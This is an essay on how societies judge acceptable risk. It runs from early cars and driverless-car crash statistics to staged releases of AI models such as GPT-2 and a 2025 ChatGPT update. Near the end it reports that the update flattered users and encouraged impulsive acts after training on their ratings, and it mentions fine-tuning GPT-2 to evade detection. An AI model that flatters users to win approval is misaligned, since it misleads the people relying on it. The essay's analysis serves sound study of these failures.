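Starr's method is a form of bootstrapping, which relies on the risks society already tolerates. In 1980 Fischhoff and colleagues compared it with the alternatives in a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*.

One alternative is professional judgement. An engineer follows the profession's codes and habits and decides when a bridge is strong enough. This is quick, and engineers know things about bridges that no formula captures, but they aren't trained to decide how much money a stranger's life is worth. Another alternative is formal analysis, such as adding up costs and benefits. The analyst has to write down the value of a life, so others can attack it, as they did with Ford's memo on fuel leaks. Formal analysis also looks more objective than it is, since the analyst chooses which consequences to count.

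Bootstrapping relies on decisions that people actually made, so it avoids both the expert's private judgement and the analyst's invented prices. But it assumes those decisions were good ones. Some were uninformed, like those of people who took up smoking before anyone had linked it to cancer. Others weren't free. A miner in a town with one employer takes the dangerous job at the wage on offer, and he is counted as having accepted the risk for the money. Others were unjust, because the people who lived downwind of a factory were not the people who got rich from it. If a regulator bases the standard for a new technology on past choices like these, the standard will have the same faults.

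Fischhoff and his colleagues thought none of the approaches was adequate alone. They also objected to calling a risk acceptable in isolation, because people accept options, along with the risks that come with them. A commuter who has to choose between a car and a two-hour walk takes the car. If he could have had a safer car at the same price, or a decent bus, he might have refused the same risk even though his attitude to danger was unchanged.

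Sales are poor evidence of what level of safety people find acceptable. They show only that customers preferred the product as it was to going without it or to whatever else was for sale. The cars of 1955 sold well with rigid steering columns, but few buyers knew that a less rigid column was possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 goals, which tied reactor risk to existing death rates, are open to the same objection, though they at least set the reactor risk at a thousandth of the existing risk.

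### How the car won the streets

The early car is a good test of whether use shows acceptance, since US car registrations rose from about 8 million in 1920 to about 23 million in 1929. Judging by sales alone, the public was very happy with the car.

The historian Peter Norton gave a different account in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before the car, people walked, traded and played in city streets, and custom and the courts generally supported their right to do so. Anyone who drove a fast, heavy machine among them was responsible for not hitting them. Most of the people killed by cars in cities were pedestrians, and many were children. Newspapers called drivers murderers, angry crowds sometimes attacked them, and some cities put up monuments to the dead children, much as they did for soldiers.

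In 1923 members of the public in Cincinnati proposed a safety standard for cars. About 42,000 people, in a city of some 400,000, signed a petition for a ballot measure that would have required every car to have a governor, a device that stopped it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. Alarmed, local car dealers and motoring clubs wrote to every car owner in the city and advertised heavily against the measure, and voters rejected it in November.

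The voters of Cincinnati, many of whom had no car, turned down the chance to slow cars down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the car was simply forced on the public. But the vote doesn't clearly show that the public accepted the risk either. The industry had far more money to spend on the campaign than the petitioners, and the children who were most at risk couldn't vote. People could also reject one crude device without being happy with the number of deaths.

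According to Norton, the fight in Cincinnati persuaded the car industry and its allies across the country that they had to organise. They set out to shift the blame for accidents. An industry association offered newspapers a free service that turned local accident reports into finished articles, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Motoring clubs paid for safety lessons that taught children to keep out of the street. Campaigners also popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in a city. Cities began to fine people for crossing where they liked. By about 1930 most people took for granted that streets were for cars.

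So people accepted the risk of cars only after cars were in use, and the people selling cars helped to produce that acceptance. A researcher who surveyed Americans in 1935 would have found that they blamed careless walkers and saw a certain number of deaths as a necessary part of modern life. That finding would have been accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to what people would have agreed to in 1920, before the campaign and before cars dominated the streets.

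In *Quantifying Accidents* (2014), the sociologist Itai Vardi described another way that road deaths came to seem ordinary. Safety campaigners published statistics of the deaths to shock people into action, but over the years the public got used to the numbers instead. The National Safety Council even forecast how many Americans would die over a holiday weekend, and a total that can be predicted seems less scandalous.

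In a staged release, complaints may die down because people have got used to the risk or have learned to blame the victims. The developer has an interest in treating their silence as consent, and usually has the means to encourage that silence.

Use can also spread without approval for a less sinister reason. A person who walks through streets full of cars can make herself safer by driving instead. Each new driver makes the street worse for those still on foot, some of whom then buy cars too. They might all have preferred the street as it was, even though each of them acted sensibly.

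### Whether later voters accepted the car

The obvious reply is that whatever the motor lobby did in the 1920s can't explain why people born later have continued to support the car. They knew how many people cars killed and they could vote, yet they kept the car, and no serious party has proposed abolishing it.

Votes are better evidence than purchases that people accept a technology's risk, because people who don't own the product can also vote. Americans have also settled particular questions about car safety through their elected representatives, as when Congress dropped the seat-belt interlock requirement after drivers complained. The long record of democratic support for cars is considerable evidence that people think having them is worth the danger, even though suburbs without buses have made living without a car much harder than it was in 1920.

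Voters' choice to keep the car is weak evidence about how safe a car has to be. The voters who kept it also supported changing it, and the death rate per mile has fallen by more than 90% since 1925. They never endorsed the death rate at any given time as the right one. Voters in other rich democracies also kept the car, with less than half the American death rate on average. If keeping the car showed that Americans accepted their death rate, it also showed that other countries accepted a much lower one for the same technology and much the same benefit. The difference came from decisions about belts, speed, alcohol and roads, which each country had to make separately.

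### The AI risk that people say they would accept

For AI, surveys and behaviour seem to conflict. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. He gives the risk of dying on a commercial flight as one in 30 million. Expert forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% to 12%, which he calculates is at least 4,000 times too high.

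Noetel, a psychologist who favours stronger regulation, gets that ratio by comparing unlike things. He puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher means about 600,000 deaths a year. That figure is an average over possible futures, not a count of actual deaths from AI. In most of those futures there is no catastrophe, but in a few an enormous number of people die. It's reasonable to worry about those few, but the public's wish for airline safety doesn't show how to compare them with a small, steady number of plane crashes.

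Airline safety has no obvious meaning for a chatbot either. If one use of the chatbot counts as one flight, and people use it a billion times a day, a limit of one death per 30 million uses would allow 33 deaths a day, or about 12,000 a year. Few of the 94% are likely to have meant that. They probably meant that AI should be very safe and that somebody other than the company should check.

Questions that state a tradeoff are more informative. In the same survey, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. These answers are hypothetical, and respondents can't easily picture the harm a ten-year delay could cause, such as a treatment arriving too late for a relative.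 But they suggest that many people would choose a much lower risk than the forecasters expect them to face.

The responses also show that the public is far from agreeing on a single level of acceptable risk. If half of the respondents refuse a 1% risk even on those generous terms, many of the others are presumably willing to take it. That disagreement is harmless in skiing, because cautious people can stay at home. A catastrophe would affect both groups, so somebody has to choose one level for everyone, and averaging their preferences wouldn't make the choice fair.

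AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, notes that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences about AI oversight against the trade-offs each option involves. More often, they ask for a general verdict. In Safe AI Campaign's January 2026 survey, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and almost two thirds thought it was moving too fast. A survey's sponsor and wording can influence the answers, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

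Two in five American adults were already using AI products in August 2024. This doesn't show that fears about AI are insincere, because the people who use it are often the same people who worry about it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, found that frequent users of AI still supported regulating it. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but its finding isn't surprising, as most drivers probably support speed limits too.

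A person can consistently use a chatbot and fear an AI catastrophe, because the risks are different. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter runs a small risk of getting a bad letter, and if she keeps coming back, she has probably decided that the risk is worth it. If she were one of 100 million users and quit, she would lose the product's benefits but barely change the chance that a future model helps a terrorist or escapes its developers' control. She is exposed to that danger whether or not she uses AI, so her use doesn't show how much of it she accepts.

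People do hold back from using a technology when that protects them. When the Australian survey asked what stops people using AI, 57% named privacy, which people can partly protect by not sharing personal information with a chatbot, and 32% said they didn't trust the companies making it. A developer could learn from people who stay away for these reasons, but its usage figures don't include them.

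## How much driving it takes to know that a driverless car is safe

A company can put a few hundred driverless cars on the streets of one city, count their miles and crashes, and compare their record with that of human drivers before releasing thousands more. Staged release should work well here because driverless cars do one job and governments have counted the harm from driving for about a century. But deaths are rare, and a small first stage can only measure harms that happen often enough to show up in it.

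### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is then the one for which

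e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n units of exposure without a harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm's rate is about 3/n. The rule applies to patients as well as miles. If a drug harms none of 3,000 volunteers, it might still harm one patient in 1,000.

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. To show that it is no deadlier than that, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million). Kalra and Paddock (2016) posed the same problem in *Driving to safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the distance at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night.

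A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times safer would fail about one time in four. A fleet could still pass after one death, but the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 430 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers by a given amount takes much longer. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.88 per 100 million miles, the test requires a little over 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. A count of deaths varies by chance by roughly its own square root, and a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only when it is about two and a half times that size. The difference of 25 deaths is two and a half times the square root of 99. RAND's 100 cars would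 need about 500 years to drive that far, and detecting a 5% improvement would take more than 200 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot demonstrate safety from deaths and injuries by test driving alone before they release the cars.

These calculations assume that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock called this unrealistic, since nobody would develop a car without precautions that already give some confidence in it. He and his colleagues asked instead how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a car is either as safe as a human driver or three times as deadly. Engineers who begin by thinking the two equally likely should be 90% sure that the car is the safe one after 100 million miles without a death. Sceptics who begin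 at 10% should be only 50% sure after the same miles. How convincing a first stage without deaths is therefore depends on the evidence the company had before it started.

### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Injuries are far commoner than deaths, so a small fleet can measure them sooner. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash rates for human drivers in the cities where it operates. The rule of three turns each rate into a distance:

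| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that would show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Death (whole United States) | 0.011 | 273 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Any real fleet will have some injury crashes, so its owner has to compare two rates, which takes much less driving for more common harms than for rare ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the cars were enough for the company to detect moderate to large differences in how often minor collisions happened.

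By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires for deaths. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Waymo's record also isn't free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

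The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports Waymo's finding that human drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes on ordinary streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, whose rate is about a third of the average. If deaths follow the same pattern, a company would need about 820 million miles without a death to show that its cars were as safe as Boston's drivers.

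Using injuries as a stand-in for deaths assumes that the two fall together. In the cities that *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers, human drivers had about one fatal crash for every 68 that caused lesser injuries. Driverless cars don't get drunk and are designed to keep to the speed limit, so their crashes may be less deadly. But they may also have faults that no human driver has. Suppose a fleet's only deaths come from a software error that kills one person every 50 million miles on average. That is two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The error would add only 0.02 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's present rate of 0.67, which nobody would notice, and there is about an 80% chance that it would kill no one in the first ten million miles.

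Companies try to fill this gap with simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but it can't reveal a new way that the software might kill someone, because the crashes in the sample all had human drivers.

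### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California lets driverless cars onto its roads in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a trained driver at the wheel, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer its cars to the public. To test without a driver, a company must certify that the car can drive itself in the places and conditions the company names, keep a link to a remote operator, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the car. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Neither regulator requires a company to show that its crash rate is below a stated number.

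Safety drivers are supposed to protect the public while a company tests its cars, but they also make it hard to tell how safe the cars would be without them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as ordinary human drivers. That rate reflects the person and the machine together, so it's a poor guide to the machine alone. Safety drivers also don't always prevent crashes, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

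By the time of that comparison, Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles to the commission under its pilot permit. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had reported about 750,000 across its pilot and deployment. With no deaths in 750,000 miles, the rule of three can exclude only death rates above 400 per 100 million miles, or about 360 times the national rate. Nonfatal crashes, which are more common, were more informative and showed that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

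In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have realised that someone was under the car.

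On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account of the meeting. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

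Staged release partly worked, because Cruise had hundreds of cars on the road rather than hundreds of thousands when it discovered a fault it had evidently not tested for, and the DMV could take them off the road within weeks. The DMV acted mostly because one crash showed that the software could do something appalling and because it no longer trusted Cruise to describe what had happened, rather than because of a measured crash rate. A regulator that relies on the developer for evidence from each stage can't run a staged release once it stops trusting the developer.

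### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, takes its human baseline from police-reported crashes and traffic counts in 2023 for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It then adjusts that baseline to match where and when Waymo's cars drive.

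| Crashes with | Waymo against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag set off | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% |

The interval is widest for the rarest harm, as the arithmetic would predict, but even its lower end is a very large improvement.

The adjustment for time of day matters a lot. People crash most often between midnight and four in the morning, when many of them are tired or drunk, and Awan reports that Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as human drivers do. Human drivers who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver, so a comparison without the adjustment would understate Waymo's safety advantage. But the adjustment also gives more weight to hours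 when many human drivers are tired or drunk. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo is estimated to have avoided, 189 would have happened between eight in the evening and four in the morning. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver at two in the morning, the gain is probably smaller than 82%.

Waymo's own researchers produced those figures, but from crash reports that the law requires the company to file. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used a different method. Driverless car companies must report minor crashes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers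 was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven very little. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, show about the same improvement.

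Two studies with different methods and interests both found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do on ordinary city streets. This evidence is a success for staged release, and no laboratory could have produced it, but it covers only one company. Other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars have driven, and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, but that mix doesn't show how often the cars crash. A regulator who wanted to learn from a staged release would first have to require every company to report its miles.

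Waymo's record also combines years of driving with different software and hardware. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing the system. A new version may well be safer than the last, but strictly speaking it starts with no miles of its own. Splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to compare.

### Faults that the crash rates missed

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars whose software had let them run into gates and chains. That autumn officials in Austin recorded 19 cases of its cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, once while a pupil was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo updated the software and in December announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. But most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over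 school bus safety violations*. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Waymo said it had received no citations for illegally passing school buses since March.

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after several had driven past closure signs into construction zones, according to Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Cars did this again, and in November California barred Waymo from its freeways. The company then stopped using freeways anywhere in the country and issued another recall covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That day it also issued a separate recall for cars that failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. Two federal agencies are also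 investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

Nobody reported a collision or an injury when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Those incidents therefore do not appear in the injury figures, even though a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could easily kill a worker. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The recall was based on individual incidents that somebody saw, recognised as dangerous and reported.

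Software recalls are easier to carry out than the recalls of the 1970s because the company can update every car without waiting for owners to visit a garage. But a mistake in Waymo's software, or in the repair, can put thousands of cars at risk of the same error on the same day, whereas one human driver's failure to understand a closed ramp doesn't affect the other drivers in the city.

### Which driver the car has to beat

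Even if everyone accepted Waymo's figures, they would still have to decide whether beating the average human driver is good enough. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a publication that campaigns for safer streets, called the human standard "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. Teoh and his colleagues themselves wrote that a lower crash rate doesn't make a driverless car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

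The mileage needed is considerably higher if a fleet is compared only with sober drivers. About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes involving a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 1% of the miles, the death rate in all other driving is about 0.78 per 100 million miles rather than 1.10, and a fleet would need to drive about 390 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate, instead of 273 million. But the 1% is a guess. Waymo says that nobody has good figures for how far sober or attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated reliably. In simulations, the company does use an imaginary driver who is always sober and watching the road as a benchmark.

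Philip Koopman, the engineer who with William Widen compared the standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600, thinks that driverless cars must be safer than human drivers on average, but that this is not enough. He also asks that they not shift risk onto vulnerable people. In a hypothetical city, 60 people a year die inside cars and 40 die as pedestrians. If driverless cars cut the first number to 20 and raised the second to 60, total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Passengers would be safer, while pedestrians would face more risk from cars they had not chosen to ride in.

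Waymo appears to meet this condition, but it took a lot of driving to find out. In the IIHS study, its cars collided with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate. That figure rested on three crashes, and its confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far lower or far higher than the human one. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65, and seven that injured pedestrians, where they would have had about 93. A first stage large enough to measure average risk may be much too small to measure the risk to particular groups, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

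Koopman's other main condition is that the car must not drive negligently. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot use thirty years of careful driving as a defence, and Koopman would hold a computer to the same duty of care. On this view, driverless cars that illegally pass stopped school buses breach the standard regardless of their crash rate. A defender of averages could answer that American drivers do the same tens of millions of times a year, by school transport officials' estimates. But those drivers act independently, whereas cars running the same software are all liable to repeat the same violation.

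Britain has written something close to Koopman's view into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. Existing law uses similar wording to define the offence of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it.

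The standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than that of an average driver, and courts already know how to apply it to a single incident. It's much less useful as a statistical benchmark, because nobody keeps crash figures for careful and competent drivers. Ministers and regulators will have to decide what such a driver would do at a closed ramp or behind a school bus. They can make most of those decisions before any car is on the road, and public release then shows whether the car behaves as they decided it should.

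Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks that better numbers wouldn't end the argument. His 2021 paper, *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?*, draws on some 50 interviews with people who develop or research the cars, and describes two ways they talk about safety. Some point to performance, such as miles driven and crashes avoided, and expect the figures to reassure the public. Others want to know why the system behaves as it does and how anyone could test it, since a good record might not hold in a new city or after a software change. Members of the public at his workshops also asked what the cars are for. People who are asked to accept a risk want to know its purpose, and calling a car "safe enough" doesn't specify the purpose or the people for whom it is safe enough.

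A resident might reasonably accept a small risk from driverless buses that take her elderly father to hospital, but object to the same risk from empty taxis that circle her street waiting for customers. A crash rate wouldn't settle her objection, because she doesn't dispute the rate. Waymo, the company with the best evidence from staged release, takes a similar view of its own figures, at least on paper. It says that its published comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a version is safe enough.

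### Why people ask more of driverless cars

Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much safer than human drivers people want driverless cars to be. They asked 499 people in China whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some respondents judged risks from human drivers, and others judged the same risks from driverless cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents would call a risk broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times lower than the present one.

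Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), thinks people hold automated vehicles to a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people have expected these vehicles to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The complaint has some force, since holding back a car that is already safer than human drivers leads to more deaths.

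People probably demand that driverless cars be much safer than the average driver partly because they overestimate their own driving. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), who surveyed Americans, pointed to the well-known tendency of drivers to rate themselves above average. A woman who believes that she has half as many crashes as other people will see a car that is 20% safer than average as less safe than her own driving. She may be right about herself, but most drivers can't be much safer than most other drivers. Shariff and his colleagues also pointed to a general distrust of algorithms, which makes people less forgiving of a machine's error than of a person's.

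Other reasons are sensible. A driver can slow down in the rain, but a passenger in a driverless car, or a cyclist beside it, has to accept the level of safety the company provides. One faulty update can affect a whole fleet. And when a company says the car it sells is 20% safer, people may suspect that the true figure is lower and ask for a margin. That suspicion is well founded, because it takes so many miles of driving to establish a 20% improvement.

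Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times as safe as human drivers by that measure, slightly more than Liu's respondents needed to tolerate them. The stricter demand, a death rate a hundred times below today's, would mean about one death per nine billion miles. To demonstrate that rate, a fleet would have to drive some 27 billion miles without a death, a hundred times as far as Waymo has driven so far. No staged release could show that a company had reached that level of safety, so anyone who wants it has to accept an engineer's argument for it.

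## What staged releases of AI models have revealed

Waymo knows how often human drivers crash in Phoenix, so it can tell whether its cars do better. OpenAI had no comparable figure when it announced the text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019, because nobody had counted how many fake news stories people were already writing by hand. Police reports record car crashes, but not fake stories. Developers who have released AI models in stages since then have usually watched for signs of trouble without knowing how much to expect.

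They have also meant very different things by a first stage:

| Release | Who got it first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Anyone, but only the smallest of four sizes | Full model after nine months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone who signed up | An estimated 100 million users within about two months |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A small number of ChatGPT users | General release, which OpenAI began to reverse after three days |
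| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | About 150 more after two months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Businesses | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after eleven weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | No public stage | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest in 2019, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI treated size as a rough measure of danger and used what it learned from each version to decide about releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the misuses that the company's researchers and their partners feared, including fake news, emails that impersonate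 someone and abusive social media posts written in bulk.

While the public had the small versions of GPT-2, four outside groups studied the model's risks under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University looked at whether people believe machine-written news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's writing after someone had trained it further on a particular subject.

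The Cornell researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each version continue it 20 times and kept the three or four most readable attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for the real article. A follow-up without hand-picked outputs found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. These results suggested that the final release would add fairly little to a danger that was already public, which is the sort of evidence staging is supposed to produce.

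The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it learned fairly quickly to produce text expressing each ideology. The extra training also made its text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-generated.

OpenAI's best detector could tell the largest version of GPT-2's writing from human writing about 95% of the time, but that accuracy would still produce many false alarms on a website where machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 posts are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be by people. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to need other clues as well, such as how long an account takes to write a post.

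OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It sorted possible abusers into amateurs, programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It found some talk of misuse, which had declined by May and came from people who didn't seem able to carry it out. It found no campaign and no clear sharing of malicious code. But governments don't plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. So its "minimal evidence of misuse" was decent evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about the other two groups.

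OpenAI never said how much misuse would have stopped it from releasing the largest version of GPT-2. By the autumn it also had less choice, because students at Brown University had already built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. The staged release changed some habits but no safety standard. OpenAI published a template for its research agreements, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released its own model in a similarly gradual way.

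### Whether the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced

In 2019, many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Altman partly agreed in April 2026, calling the company's worry "misplaced" but crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, had objected to a similar account a year earlier. OpenAI's March 2025 statement on safety traced its caution about GPT-2 to the belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Brundage replied that none of the caution rested on that belief, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each step, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. He granted that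 publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but he didn't think that made it responsible given what the company knew in 2019. He mainly worried that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wants to slow a later release may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage has the better argument. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%. Nineteen times out of twenty, no serious misuse would occur, and the precaution would look unnecessary afterwards even if it had been worth taking. It also caused researchers little inconvenience, since they waited nine months for the largest version but could use the smaller ones in the meantime.

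Altman is right that GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm. But in May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations that had used its later models, though it saw no sign that the models had helped them gain much of an audience. Researchers had correctly identified this kind of misuse in 2019, years before a model was good enough to be of much use for it. An uneventful first stage with a weak model is therefore poor evidence about the harm a much stronger one might do.

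Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. The four sizes of GPT-2 fitted that description quite well, because each was two to three times the size of the last and otherwise much the same. Trager doubted that the differences between OpenAI's later systems would be so small.

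### ChatGPT and the flattering update

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up in November 2022, and by October 2025 it reported more than 800 million weekly users. When a company updates a product of that size for everyone at once, the public release has only one stage.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users soon posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

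OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a public post a few days later. Among other changes, it had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. The update did well in automated tests before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead.

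The earlier stage of testing misled OpenAI because it measured how much users liked the model. Users enjoyed the flattery, so it registered as an improvement. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made the company more confident. But a few testers did notice that something was wrong. OpenAI could have discovered the problem without hundreds of millions of users by taking those testers seriously and using a measure that didn't reward flattery.

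After the launch, staged release worked much as its advocates say it should. People recognised the fault within days, OpenAI could undo the update because the model ran on the company's own computers, and the company changed its rules. It said it would block a launch over such problems even when the model's measured results were good, add tests for flattery, and let volunteers try some updates first.

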